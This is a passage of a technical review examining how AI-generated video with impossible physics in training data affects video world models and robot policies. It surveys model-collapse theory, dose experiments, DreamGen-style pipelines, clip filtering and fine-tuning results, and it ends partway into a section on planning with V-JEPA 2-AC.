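In 5 percent of the clips, the ball hovers where the hand left it, and those clips are otherwise identical to the rest.

A model that makes a single prediction and trains on squared error does best by predicting the average, which is 0.95 × 1.23, or about 1.17 m, even though every ball in the training set falls either 1.23 m or not at all. The average is 5 percent short at every moment of the fall, so the predicted ball speeds up smoothly, as if gravity were 9.3 metres per second squared instead of 9.8. A person watching the prediction would have trouble seeing the error. If the model trains on absolute error instead, its best prediction is the median, which stays at 1.23 m until hovering clips outnumber normal ones.

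Models that sample possible futures, such as Kairos and DreamZero, don't have to blend a normal fall and a hover into one prediction. Each video from a model that matches its data exactly has a 19 in 20 chance of showing a normal fall and a 1 in 20 chance of showing a hover. Over 20 videos, the chance of at least one hover is 64 percent.

### When a clip's look reveals its origin

As with the floating cup, a network may learn to make the ball hover only in scenes that look generated. Suppose 10 of every 100 training clips are generated, and the ball hovers in half of those. A model that can't tell generated clips from real ones will make the ball hover in 5 percent of all scenes. If the model can always tell them apart, the ball will hover in half of the scenes that look generated and in none that look filmed. A robot's camera supplies scenes that look filmed, so the error would rarely affect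 the robot.

Now suppose only 8 of the 10 generated clips are recognisable. The other 2 look like the 90 real ones, and one of those 2 shows the ball hovering. The model will then generate a hovering ball in 1 of every 92 scenes that look filmed, or 1.1 percent.

Filtering out most of the generated clips therefore doesn't guarantee a large drop in physics errors. A detector that removed exactly those 8 recognisable clips would cut the generated share of the dataset from 10 to 2.2 percent, but the model would still generate a hover in 1.1 percent of filmed-looking scenes, because it could already keep the errors in the removed clips separate. Detectors and world models won't usually recognise exactly the same clips, since a detector can use fine pixel patterns that a world model's compressed code may discard.

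### Model collapse

Fears about training on generated data mostly come from research on model collapse, the loss of quality or diversity when developers train models repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training data in round $t$ as

$$D_t = (1 - \lambda_t)\,D_0 + \lambda_t\,p_t$$

where $D_0$ is human-made data, $p_t$ is the output of the current model and $\lambda_t$ is the share of that output in the mixture. Errors build up because each model trains on a finite sample, can represent the data only approximately, and never finds the best possible fit.

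In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) analysed the first of these causes. They assumed that the frequency of the $i$-th most common kind of event is proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than 1. A model's $T_0$ training samples will probably not include kinds much rarer than one in $T_0$, so the model can generate only roughly the $T_0^{1/\beta}$ most common kinds. With $\beta$ at 1.5 and a million samples, it can generate about 10,000 kinds.

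If this happens $n$ times in a row and a final model then trains on $T$ samples of the last output, its error is, up to constant factors,

$$E_n \approx T^{-c} + n\,T_0^{-c}, \qquad c = 1 - \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Giving the final model more data shrinks the first term but not the second, because more generated data can't restore events that earlier models never produced.

If any fixed share $\pi$ of the training samples is real, the error stalls for a while as the dataset grows, then starts to fall again. Halving the real share doubles the length of the stall. After the stall, the error is about $(\pi T)^{-c}$, as though the model had trained on only the real samples. With 95 percent real data and $\beta$ at 1.5, this is less than 2 percent above the error from an entirely real dataset of the same size. Dohmatob and colleagues derived this result for problems with one right answer, and found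 a weaker effect when the answers are partly random. Their experiments used text and arithmetic.

This result is less reassuring about physics errors than it appears, because in the basic model, generated data omits rare events but gets every remaining event right. The model doesn't include wrong outcomes in common situations, such as a ball that hovers. The theory is more informative about the risk that generated video will contain too few slips, spills and breakages, which a robot also needs to predict.

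### Replacing real data and adding to it

The results depend heavily on whether the original data is kept. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements. Under replacement, each model trains only on the previous model's output. Under accumulation, each model trains on the original data and all the output so far, or on a fixed-size sample of both. In the earlier work the paper summarises, replacement makes the variety of the output shrink to nothing or the error grow without limit, while accumulation can keep the error bounded.

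To see why with the ball, suppose every new generator copies the hovering in its training data and also makes the ball hover in 5 percent of the clips that should have been normal. Under replacement, the share of hovering clips after $n$ rounds is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 40 percent after ten rounds. If 90 percent of each training set stays real, the share levels off at 5.5 percent. Only about half a percentage point of that comes from older generators, and the rest is the newest generator's own error.

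A web crawl is much closer to accumulation than to replacement, because most of the old footage is still online. Training on a single crawl isn't a loop, because the model gets the generated clips in one batch and from many other generators. Those generators make different mistakes, whereas a model that trains on its own output keeps reinforcing the same ones. A loop does form over the years, as new generators train on a web that contains the output of earlier ones, but it is slow and includes a great deal of real video.

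Xie and Hu are more pessimistic, writing that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse and that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. It may be irreversible for an individual model, but a developer who has kept the original footage can train a new one. The results on accumulation suggest that keeping this footage is the main safeguard.

Xie and Hu's review also describes a risk that doesn't require a loop. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate data with no apparent connection to that trait. A second model fine-tuned on the data acquired the trait, but only if both models had started from the same base model. If something similar happens with video, clips from Wan could affect a robot model built on Wan more than one built on something else, and filtering out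 clips with visible errors would not prevent it. The review reports the effect for text and images, so for video this is a guess.

### Image experiments at different doses

The image experiments have the most clearly defined proportions of generated data, but many used generators that are now old. In *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*, Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022) used an early version of Stable Diffusion. They prompted it with the 1,000 category names from ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labeled photographs, as in "A photo of African elephant". They then replaced 20, 40, 80 or 100 percent of the real images with generated ones and trained new models on each mixture.

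Replacing photographs with anything else could lower a classifier's accuracy, so as a control, the researchers swapped in other real photographs from the web. They also trained a small image generator on each mixture and reported results including FID (a common measure of how far generated images are from real ones overall) and recall (the share of the variety in real images that the generator covers).

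| Share replaced | Classifier accuracy, generated images | Classifier accuracy, other real photos | Generator's FID (lower is better) | Generator's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.7% | 75.7% | 14.9 | 0.644 |
| 20% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 12.6 | 0.621 |
| 40% | 72.6% | 73.9% | 11.0 | 0.585 |
| 80% | 65.3% | 68.3% | 12.5 | 0.490 |
| 100% | 15.7% | 61.3% | 16.9 | 0.364 |

When generated images made up 20 percent of the training data, the classifier lost 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. It lost 0.6 points when other real photographs made up that share, so only about half of the small loss comes from the images being generated. Accuracy collapses when all the images are generated, but no web crawl consists entirely of generated images. These figures give little support to Wan's claim that less than 10 percent can do significant harm, although Wan's team was training a much larger generator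 and may have measured something else.

The small generator's FID improved at 20 and 40 percent contamination, but its recall fell. Its images were cleaner but less varied. A developer who looked only at FID would conclude that contamination had helped. Similarly, a world model's general quality score could improve while the model loses unusual motions.

Hataya and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to this lack of variety. Some images were plainly wrong, including an elephant with two trunks, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of wrong images from that of repetitive ones. More elaborate prompts made the images somewhat more varied but did little to improve the classifier.

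Later studies repeatedly trained image models on generated images. Shi and colleagues cite several in which the models began to generate hallucinated content, including a 2023 study by Bohacek and Farid. Others have replied that collapse, measured as shrinking variance, is so slow that it rarely matters in practice. Shi and colleagues accept that variance shrinks slowly but point out that images get visibly worse much sooner. They trained a diffusion model on 32,768 small photographs, trained the next model only on its output, and repeated the process. The first models made new images, but after several rounds the models could only copy their training images.

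When image models were repeatedly trained on their own output, the distance from each generated image to the nearest training image, a measure of memorisation, fell almost exponentially from round to round. This distance correlated strongly with how spread out the training images were (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Scraped video might lead to the same problem even without repeated training on a model's own output. A channel with hundreds of near-identical AI clips adds many files but little variety, and a model is more likely to memorise such a cluster, including its physics errors.

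### Training clips that mislead a video model

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained video models from scratch on simulated scenes of moving balls. The models received the first three frames, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest. Software then measured the ball's speed in the generated frames.

When the balls had sizes and speeds within the training range, the best model's average error for steady motion was 0.012, barely above the 0.010 that the measuring software produced on correct videos. Outside that range, the error was 0.427. Neither larger models nor an increase from 30,000 to 3 million training clips reliably reduced it.

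In the most relevant experiment, Kang and colleagues trained two models only on clips of fast balls, with speeds from 2.5 to 4.0. The first model's clips showed balls moving from left to right. The second model trained on the same clips, but with some of them mirrored so that balls moved in both directions. Kang and colleagues then tested both models on slow balls. The first model made the balls move too fast. The second sometimes made a ball reverse direction with nothing to push it.

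Every mirrored clip was physically correct. The researchers call such examples "deceptive" because the model seems to have treated a fast ball going left as the closest match for a slow ball going right. In their view, the models imitate the nearest training case instead of learning a general rule. In a related test that supports this view, the training speeds were all either very low or very high, and balls of medium speed drifted towards one extreme or the other. The models handled medium speeds correctly when the researchers narrowed the gap between the training speeds.

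These results suggest that, if a model imitates its nearest examples, the proportion of generated video among clips that resemble the robot's current scene may matter more than the proportion in the whole dataset. Generated video could make up 1 percent of a dataset but half of its clips of a gripper lifting a wine glass, because few people have filmed that.

Kang and colleagues also tested which features the models use to match a new input to their training examples. When a model trained on red balls and blue squares was given a red square, it turned the square into a ball. In all 1,400 tests of color against shape, the match followed color. Across the features tested, color had the most influence, followed by size, speed and shape. If larger models behave similarly, generated clips with a distinctive palette might mostly affect scenes with that palette, which would help to contain their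 errors. But these tests used flat shapes on a plain background, where color is much more informative than it is in a real scene such as a kitchen.

More varied training data made the generated videos much more plausible. In a harder set of scenes, where several objects fall and collide, people judged 67 percent of videos of unfamiliar object combinations implausible when the model had trained on 6 combinations. That fell to 10 percent when it had trained on 60. Wide coverage of real scenes could therefore protect against a few physically impossible clips, because the training example nearest to a new scene would more often be physically correct.

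### Failed clips at different weights

An experiment closer to the problem of contaminated video comes from Wang, Nguyen and Zhao (2026), in *Alice v1*. They made a faster version of the video generator Wan 2.2 by distillation, which means training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). Wan 2.2 generated a million clips, and the team kept the best 30 percent. For a later stage of training, it mixed these with about 130,000 other videos and compared three mixtures on VBench:

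- 100 percent generated: 89.1
- 70 percent generated: 91.2
- 50 percent generated: 90.4

Wan 2.2 itself scored 84.0. The differences between the mixtures are small, and VBench isn't mainly a physics test. *Alice v1* reports that the all-generated version had physics artifacts and that the 70 percent mixture had the best physics, but it doesn't give separate physics scores for the mixtures.

In addition, about 90,000 of the 130,000 "real" videos are game recordings, computer-generated effects, robot simulations and scientific visualisations rather than camera footage. In the 70 percent mixture, only about 9 percent of the clips came from a camera. The comparison is therefore mainly between generated and rendered clips, and can't show how much real footage a model needs.

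A second test in *Alice v1* is more useful here because it varied the proportion of faulty clips. The team used classifiers to find clips with bad physics, hands or faces, then generated extra clips, both successes and failures, for the kinds of prompt that caused trouble. When the team sampled failures as often as successes, the model occasionally reproduced them. The model's physics was best when failures were sampled a fifth as often. When the team removed the failures, the improvement in physics was 40 percent smaller.

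The first result is what we would expect from the falling ball, and it's the most direct evidence that a video model can learn faults from generated clips. The last result is surprising. *Alice v1* attributes it to the model learning the boundary between success and failure, but the method it describes only samples failures less often and doesn't label them as failures. Perhaps the failed clips contained varied, difficult motion that was mostly correct, and removing them hurt the model more than their errors did.

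The training method may also have suppressed the errors at the lower dose. Part of its objective is "mode-seeking", which rewards the student for sticking to the teacher's more likely outputs. In the ball example, a model trained this way would tend to drop the 1-in-20 hover, but it would also tend to drop equally rare real events, such as a glass slipping out of a gripper.

These findings deserve some caution. *Alice v1* doesn't report how often the model reproduced failures, and it is careless in places, such as its reference list, which credits the study by Kang and colleagues to entirely different people. The test also began with a finished generator and trained the student mostly on generated clips, whereas a web crawl used for pretraining would contain mostly real ones.

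### Rendered clips with correct physics

Training on some artificial video makes the videos a model generates more physically realistic. In *Synthetic Video Enhances Physical Fidelity in Video Synthesis*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2025) started with an 8-billion-parameter generator trained only on real video. They trained it further on a mixture of real clips and about 51,000 rendered ones, which showed people moving and cameras circling objects. Human raters then judged 61 percent of its gymnastics videos successful, up from 9 percent. The share rose from 30 to 86 percent for dancing and from 20 to 80 percent for circling cameras.

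These clips came from 3D models and recorded or designed movement, so bodies kept their shape from frame to frame. The results show that video isn't harmful just because it is artificial, but they don't show that clips from a video generator are safe, because a generator doesn't guarantee that bodies keep their shape. The study also doesn't test gravity or contact.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the dose. The table gives the share of videos that followed the prompt without looking rendered:

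| Share of rendered clips | 3,000 training steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 15,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% | 85% | 80% |

The model trained on the same number of rendered clips at 10 percent for 15,000 steps as at 50 percent for 3,000 steps, and the success rates are nearly equal. Over this range, the total number of rendered clips seems to explain the results better than their percentage does. If false motion behaves the same way, a small share of bad clips could have a sizable effect in a long training run. In a very long run, though, the model would also train on far more real clips of the same motion, so the percentage should matter again.

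Other results from the study help show whether a model repeats a clip's errors only in videos that look like that clip. When the captions marked rendered clips with words like "animated" or "rendered", the success rate for a dance move was 90 percent. Without those words it was 12.5 percent, and the failures were mostly cartoonish people or collapsing bodies. The captions let the model keep the rendered look separate while still using the movement from those clips in realistic videos, as intended.

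Correct movement carried over from one visual style to another, and nothing in the training objective would stop false movement from doing the same. Generated-looking clips could therefore affect scenes that don't look generated. For the same reason, keeping suspect clips and adding "AI-generated" to their captions may not be a good alternative to deleting them. The captions might keep the clips' look out of ordinary videos but still let their motion in.

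Movement also transferred better from clips that looked more real. Success on circling shots fell from 85 to 22.5 percent with crude 3D models, and success on gymnastics fell from 83.3 to 41.7 percent with low-quality rendering. By the same logic, a convincing generated clip with subtly wrong motion could do more damage than an obvious fake.

Simulators can also supply physical information for training video models. In *Particle Forcing*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model on equal numbers of simulated and real clips. For the simulated clips, the teacher also received the positions of particles on the moving object and the depth of the visible surfaces. A student model then learned from the teacher to generate videos without that information, and its score on the corrected Physics-IQ benchmark rose from 32.64 to 40.00.

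The student's videos also moved much less, and its score on VBench's measure of how much happens in a video fell from 31.5 to 12.3. Some of the gain in physics may therefore come from showing less motion, as with the nearly motionless robots in the PhysicsLENS study. Dong and colleagues also compared training on simulation alone with training on an equal mixture of simulated and real clips, but they report only examples. In one, the ripples around a floating lantern hardly moved after training on simulation alone but spread more naturally when real clips were added.

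### Generated clips with a corrective signal

A model can even improve by training on its own output if there is a way to tell good clips from bad. *SIFT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a common fault in which a model confuses camera movement with object movement. For example, when prompted for a camera circling a parked car, the model may make the car drift as well.

The method has the model generate a rough video from pure noise, guided by a written prompt. A classifier then labels the video according to whether the camera moved, the object moved, both did or neither did. The prompt already specifies the correct label, so the training loss can penalise a mismatch directly. Training alternates between two classifiers, because a model trained against only one learns to exploit its quirks. It also includes a standard loss on real clips to preserve visual quality.

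Human raters scored the results for physical common sense from 1 to 5:

| Model | Only the camera should move | Only the object should move |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1, small version | 2.79 | 2.75 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning on 4,000 real clips | 3.53 | 2.43 |
| After SIFT | 4.24 | 3.84 |

The model learned more from its own faulty videos paired with a correction than from real videos without one. Scraped clips have no such correction. The classifiers in *SIFT* also check only which things moved, so they would accept a video of a ball moving upwards when someone let go of it.

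The researchers explain the weak result of ordinary fine-tuning with another experiment. They added noise to 1,000 real videos and measured how well Wan could restore them. Its error was almost the same when they shuffled the frames first. Enough of the original usually shows through the noise for the model to restore each frame without working out how things should move. Much of ordinary training may therefore have little effect on what a model learns about motion, whether the physics in the clips is right or wrong. That would slow the damage from contaminated clips but also make a physics error harder to remove afterwards with real footage.

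### The untested dose

None of these studies pretrains video models on different doses of physically impossible generated video and then measures the motion they learn. The closest cases are *Alice v1*, where faulty clips entered during distillation, and the mirrored-ball experiment, where the clips entered during training from scratch but obeyed the laws of physics. Kang and colleagues have a simulator, models small enough to train many times and software that measures speed to within about 0.01. To run a basic dose test with their set-up, someone would have to make the ball hover in 1, 5 or 10 percent of the training clips and give those clips a distinctive look in some runs but not in others.

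## Robot policies trained on generated video

Nobody appears to have put physically impossible clips into a robot policy's web pretraining data and measured how the robot behaves. The closest evidence comes from roboticists who deliberately train policies on generated video. They know which clips are generated, can train the same policy with and without them, and count how often the robot completes its task. Generated clips can make up half or all of such a policy's training data, so any serious damage from bad physics should be easier to see than after training on a contaminated web crawl. Mei and colleagues list predictions that violate physics among the open problems for video models in robotics.

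### From a generated clip to motor commands

Jang, Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA set out the standard method in *DreamGen* (2025). It has four steps:

1. Adapt a video model to the robot. People steer the robot remotely, and the developers fine-tune a video generator, usually Wan 2.1, on the recordings. They train only a small set of added weights, so that the model forgets less of what it learned from internet video.
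2. Generate clips. The model receives a picture of the scene and an instruction, such as "pour the water", and generates a video of the robot doing the task.
3. Infer the actions. An inverse dynamics model $g$ predicts the motor commands between two frames, $o_t$ and $o_{t+H}$: $(\hat{a}_t, \ldots, \hat{a}_{t+H}) = g(o_t, o_{t+H})$. It then moves along by one frame and repeats this through the clip.
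4. Train the policy. For each frame and instruction, the policy learns to output the inferred commands.

The inverse dynamics model normally trains on the same recordings as the video model. It receives no instruction and no readings from the robot's joints, so its labels depend entirely on the video frames.

### What label the floating cup would get

Suppose the second step produces a robot version of the cup clip in which the cup starts to rise at frame 40 but the fingers don't close until frame 46. The damage depends on what the hand does during those six frames.

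If the open hand rises along with the cup, the correct label for its movement is "raise the open hand", and the policy learns the same empty-handed lift as in the NEO example.

If the cup rises off the counter by itself and the hand stays still until it closes on the cup in midair, the commands may all be labeled correctly but paired with false images. The policy learns to close the fingers when the cup is already off the counter. A real cup never rises by itself, so the robot may hold its hand open and wait.

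The inverse dynamics model could also compensate for the clip's error by accident. In its real training data, cups rise only when something grips them, so it may infer from the rising cup that the fingers are closed and label the grasp at frame 40. That label would be harmless if the fingers were already around the cup, but too early if they weren't.

In *Dream.exe*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight video models generate robot videos for 101 simulated household tasks, converted the motion into commands and ran them in a physics simulator. The recurring failures included levitating objects, phantom grasps and arm movements that broke down, and the last two accounted for most of the failed trials.

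Actions inferred from a video can also be wrong when the video is physically accurate. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) checked 400 generated clips by hand for *RoboCurate* and found 27 in which the robot's movement looked accurate but the inferred commands didn't match it. Errors in estimated depth can also make the commands wrong. When Zhao and colleagues ran their software on videos of the simulated robot instead of generated ones, the extracted commands completed only 60.4 percent of tasks. Replacing the estimated depth with the simulator's true depth raised this to 98.1 percent. A robot's failure after following a generated clip therefore doesn't prove that the clip was physically impossible.

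### Success rates with and without generated clips

Jang and colleagues tested their method on three real robots, with only 10 to 13 real demonstrations for most tasks:

| Robot | Real demonstrations only | Real plus generated |
|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid, 4 tasks | 37% | 46.4% |
| Franka arm, 3 tasks | 23% | 37% |
| SO-100 arm, 2 tasks | 21% | 45.5% |

Real and generated demonstrations were sampled equally often, so half of the training samples were generated. That is a far higher share than any plausible web crawl would contain, and the policies still improved. But a policy with 10 demonstrations can improve a lot with almost any extra data, and that improvement could hide a good deal of harm from the generated video.

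The humanoid also learned tasks for which it had no real demonstrations. The team had recorded it only picking things up and putting them down, then generated 50 clips for each of 14 new tasks, such as opening a microwave and ironing a shirt. Average success rose from 11.2 to 43.2 percent. The baseline was above zero partly because some tasks gave half marks for picking up the object. In rooms the robot had never been in, success rose from 0 to 28.5 percent.

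In simulated kitchens, Jang and colleagues increased the number of generated clips to 333 times the number of real demonstrations in the smallest dataset. The success rate rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of clips. The gains didn't level off or reverse, as they might have if physics errors had been building up in the policy. A policy trained only on generated clips completed 20.6 percent of attempts, so the clips were useful but poor substitutes for real demonstrations.

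*From Passive Video to Editable Experience* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a Franka arm. Policies trained only on generated video succeeded 55.2 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent after training on 50 real demonstrations. Adding generated clips to real ones raised success by 11.3 percentage points.

Some world models generate each frame from a command, so the command serves as the label and no action has to be inferred from the video. A cup could still rise too early in the generated video, and the policy would then be trained on a real command paired with a false result.

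Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the model RoboScape to predict depth and follow moving points as well as generate video, in order to improve its physics. On a simple simulated lifting task, a policy trained on 200 generated demonstrations succeeded 91 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for one trained on 200 real demonstrations. With only 50 generated demonstrations, the success rate was 40 percent.

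On LIBERO, a harder set of simulated tasks, the team trained a policy called π0 on 200 real demonstrations and varying numbers of generated ones. Average success rose from 65.2 percent with no generated demonstrations to 66.6 percent with 200 and 79.1 percent with 800. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained on 1,000 real demonstrations, so it can't show how much worse a generated demonstration is than a real one.

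Shang and colleagues write that even minor physical inconsistencies can dramatically compromise a policy. They could have tested this by training policies on output from the versions of RoboScape they trained without the depth and motion objectives, but they compared those versions only on video quality and control.

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, made the fairest comparison between generated and real demonstrations, because they kept the number fixed at 100. A person steered a robot inside the learned simulator, watching the predicted frames, and the team trained policies on the recordings. They then tested the policies on real robots:

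| Policy | 100% generated demonstrations | 100% real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

These are average task scores, which give partial credit. The paper calls the two kinds of data comparable, and that seems right for Diffusion Policy and ACT, since each policy had only ten real trials per task and data mixture. But π0.5 lost 15.7 points, and its scores generally rose with the share of real data, so chance is a less likely explanation. False motion or the simulator's low resolution of 128 by 128 pixels could be the cause.

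The results also provide little evidence about the effects of contaminated web video, because the team trained each simulator from scratch on about 600 recordings of the robot doing the same task. Policies scored slightly higher in simulation than in reality on three of the four tasks used for the comparison, possibly because simulated objects may have been a little too easy to handle.

Generated clips gave little or no benefit in some tests. Kim and colleagues pretrained policies with and without clips made by the DreamGen method, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 demonstrations per task. Adding the clips changed success at rearranging objects from 30.9 to 30.7 percent, but raised success with hinged and sliding objects from 19.0 to 36.3 percent. On three humanoid tasks from another benchmark, success rose only from 56.9 to 57.1 percent.

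Adding generated clips to real data did not make a policy clearly worse in any of these experiments. This is good evidence that generated video is not harmful in itself. It is weaker evidence that impossible motion is harmless, because researchers reported these results to show that their methods work, and none of them counted the impossible clips in the training set.

### Whether better physics makes better policies

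Training a generator to produce more plausible robot video can help a robot complete more tasks when it follows that video. *RobotAPO* (2026) describes using preference training to steer a generator toward physically correct clips. A real robot then carried out 51 pick-and-place videos from each of two versions of the generator, with the same software to extract the actions and no filtering. It completed 33.3 percent of tasks using videos from the version with ordinary fine-tuning and 64.7 percent using videos from the version with preference training.

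This is the clearest evidence that a generator's errors affect the robot, because only the generator changed. Preference training may also have made the generator better at following instructions, so improved physics may not explain the whole result. The robot also copied each video directly, whereas a policy trains on many clips and can average out some of their errors.

Khose, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WFM-Eval*, tried to find out which errors matter by separating three kinds:

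- Task incompletion: the robot doesn't do what the instruction asked.
- Object hallucination: an object appears or vanishes with no counterpart in a real reference video.
- Implausible dynamics: an object drifts away from its position in the reference video or jumps between frames.

They compared two NVIDIA models, Cosmos-Predict2 and Cosmos-Predict2.5, on videos of the GR1 humanoid. They then fine-tuned both on LIBERO, adapted them to predict actions and measured policy success:

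| Measure | Cosmos-Predict2 | Cosmos-Predict2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects appearing or vanishing, per 100 frames | 10.9 | 21.0 |
| Drifts and jumps, per 100 frames | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Policy success on LIBERO | 95.45% | 86.70% |

Cosmos-Predict2 invented fewer objects than its successor and produced the better policy, although its objects moved less plausibly. This is weak evidence that a vanishing cup does more harm than one that slides a little. Khose and colleagues acknowledge that two models can't establish a correlation, and these two also differed in other ways. On videos of another robot, AgiBot, Cosmos-Predict2 had slightly more hallucinations than its successor, so a developer who compared hallucinations on those videos would have wrongly expected the successor to produce the better policy.

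The study doesn't report whether task completion tracks policy success, but it shows that automated judges are bad at measuring completion. The best judge agreed with human labels on 74.4 percent of videos. Its scores correlated only weakly with human completion rates (0.287), and that correlation could easily be due to chance.

Unreliable judges may also explain why *Dream.exe* (Zhao et al.) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between physical plausibility, as scored by two AI judges, and success in the simulator. The judges ranked the generator LTX 2.3 first for plausibility, but its videos led to the lowest success rate, 3.9 percent.

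Human raters ranked LTX last for plausibility. They ranked Seedance 2.0 first among the general-purpose generators, and its videos led to the highest task success rate, 16.5 percent. The paper says the human ratings confirm that plausibility and task success aren't linked, but its published averages don't support this. Across the 11 model versions, those averages give a correlation of about 0.64 between human plausibility ratings and task success. The sample is small and the models differ in other ways, but the correlation suggests that physics does matter and that the AI judges failed to measure it.

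*DreamGen* reports similar evidence from its own benchmark. Jang and colleagues trained policies on 7,000 clips from each of eight video models, and models with higher benchmark scores tended to produce better policies. However, like RBench's score, this one combines physics with something else, here instruction following, so either could explain the link.

### Discarding bad clips before training

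If impossible clips harm policies, removing them should help. Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test. They pretrained policies on 3,000 real recordings and 10,000 generated clips, filtered the clips in different ways, and fine-tuned each policy on 300 demonstrations per task:

| Filter on the generated clips | Success over 24 simulated tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| General AI judge of physics | 22.8% |
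| AI judge trained to score physics | 23.0% |
| AI judge of the robot arm's motion | 24.2% |
| Arm-motion judge plus a check on the inferred actions | 29.3% |

The two physics filters made no measurable difference. With 1,200 trials per policy, chance could easily produce a gap of one or two points. Either the impossible clips did little harm or the filters failed to find them. The second explanation is quite plausible because AI judges have a poor record on single videos.

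The check on inferred actions helped much more. The software replays the inferred commands in a simulator and drops the clip if the simulated robot moves differently from the robot in the generated video. This check caught about 70 percent of the 27 clips with good video but bad commands, while a physics judge caught only one.

The check would probably let the floating cup through because it compares the robot's motion, not the cup's. The gain is therefore good evidence that wrong action labels harm a policy, but it provides little evidence about whether floating objects do.

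*Robotic Manipulation by Imitating Generated Videos Without Physical Demonstrations* (Patel, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) also reports a large gain from filtering. The robot follows a single generated video, with no policy training. A vision-language model checks four frames of each video and rejects the video if nobody in it carries out the command. In ten trials per task, filtering raised the success rate from 80 to 100 percent for pouring water, 60 to 80 for lifting a lid, 50 to 90 for placing a spatula and 20 to 70 for sweeping.

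The filter checked whether each video followed the command, though, and in many of the bad videos nothing happened. The robot also uses separate software to grip the object before it starts to follow the video. A video in which a cup rises before the fingers close would do no harm in this system, because the robot is already holding the real cup. Developers can evidently design a robot so that some physics errors in the video don't affect it.

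A filter for physics also has to keep realistic failures. A robot that drops a cup has failed, but the cup's fall can be physically correct, and Mei and colleagues suggest that generated failures could help policies learn to recover. *FailureGen* (2026) describes generating such failures on purpose. After automated labeling and human review, its filters removed 9.8 percent of the clips in one dataset and 11.2 percent in another. Reviewers could also reject a clip for an unclear outcome, so these are not rates of physics violation.

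### How far this applies to accidental contamination

A typical web clip should influence a policy much less than a clip made for the robot. DreamGen clips start from a picture of the robot's own workspace, show the same robot and task, and train the policy directly. When training draws equally from a set of 300 generated demonstrations and a set of 10 real ones, half of the samples are generated. A web clip of a floating cup would be one among millions in early pretraining, and it would probably show a different kitchen and a human hand. If models imitate the most similar training examples, as the moving-ball experiments suggested, the robot clip would usually be more similar to the robot's task than the web clip.

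But web clips have disadvantages too. Nobody has reviewed them for a particular task, and a developer who doesn't know they are in the training data can't compare policies trained with and without them.

Wrong action labels are mostly not a problem when pretraining on web video alone, because the video has no motor commands attached and the training doesn't need any. The exception is a latent action model, which Jang and colleagues tested as an alternative to inverse dynamics. It compresses the difference between a frame and another one second later into a code, which serves as the action label. Since it needs no recorded commands, developers can train it on ordinary human video. If a cup rises during that second and nothing else changes, the code will presumably represent a rising cup, and a policy could learn that a hand can lift a cup without gripping it.

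Accidental contamination can also enter through the generator. DreamGen usually starts from the video model Wan. If a few scattered web clips led Wan to mispredict how cups behave, the generator could repeat the error in every robot clip it made. The policy would then train on many clips that show the error in a familiar room with the robot's own hand in view.

### Whether robot fine-tuning corrects false expectations

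The best hope is that real robot data overrides whatever a model has wrongly learned. For policies, Kim and colleagues provide some support. They fine-tuned their pretrained policies on either 300 or 1,000 demonstrations per task:

| Pretraining data | Success after 300 demonstrations | Success after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 15.4% | 27.9% |
| Real plus varied generated clips, unfiltered | 22.7% | 34.0% |
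| Real plus varied generated clips, filtered | 29.3% | 34.6% |

With 300 demonstrations, leaving the bad clips in lowered performance by 6.6 points. With 1,000, the drop was 0.6 points, which is well within chance. Even with 1,000 demonstrations, pretraining on the unfiltered clips still added 6.1 points over real data alone. The policy seems to have kept most of the benefit of the generated clips without most of the harm.

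This is encouraging, but the harm probably came mainly from wrong commands, which real demonstrations directly contradict. Errors a policy has learned about how objects move may be harder to correct, because successful demonstrations rarely show what happens when a grasp fails. Also, few developers have 1,000 demonstrations for every task.

The evidence for video models is less encouraging. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Wan 2.2 on recordings from the simulated kitchens used in their test, excluding the test episodes. The model's videos looked more like real robot footage, and human ratings of plausibility rose from 2.55 to about 2.9 out of 5. But task success rose only from 4.4 to 4.9 percent after 2,000 training steps and was back at 4.4 percent after 7,000. They conclude that the model learned the style of robot manipulation but not its physical constraints.

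That conclusion may be too strong, because errors in depth and action extraction also kept success low and could have hidden a modest improvement in physics. *RobotAPO* suggests that more training can help if it rewards correct motion rather than just showing the model more robot footage. Neither fine-tuning study began with a model that had learned a known error, such as cups that rise before the fingers close, so neither can show whether fine-tuning would remove that error or only make it rarer.

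## Planning errors and the safety of robots that rely on learned dynamics

The same physics error can matter more when a robot plans with a world model than when a policy trains on generated clips. Training on many clips can average out some of their errors, but a planner compares many predicted futures and acts on the most promising one, which may look promising only because the prediction is wrong.

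### One planning step

V-JEPA 2-AC is the version of Meta's V-JEPA 2 that predicts the effects of robot actions. Assran and colleagues had it plan like this:

1. Someone supplies a picture of the goal, such as a cup in the gripper. The encoder turns this picture and the current camera frame into representations, $z_g$ and $z$.
2. The planner draws 800 random actions, each a small change in the gripper's position, angle or opening.
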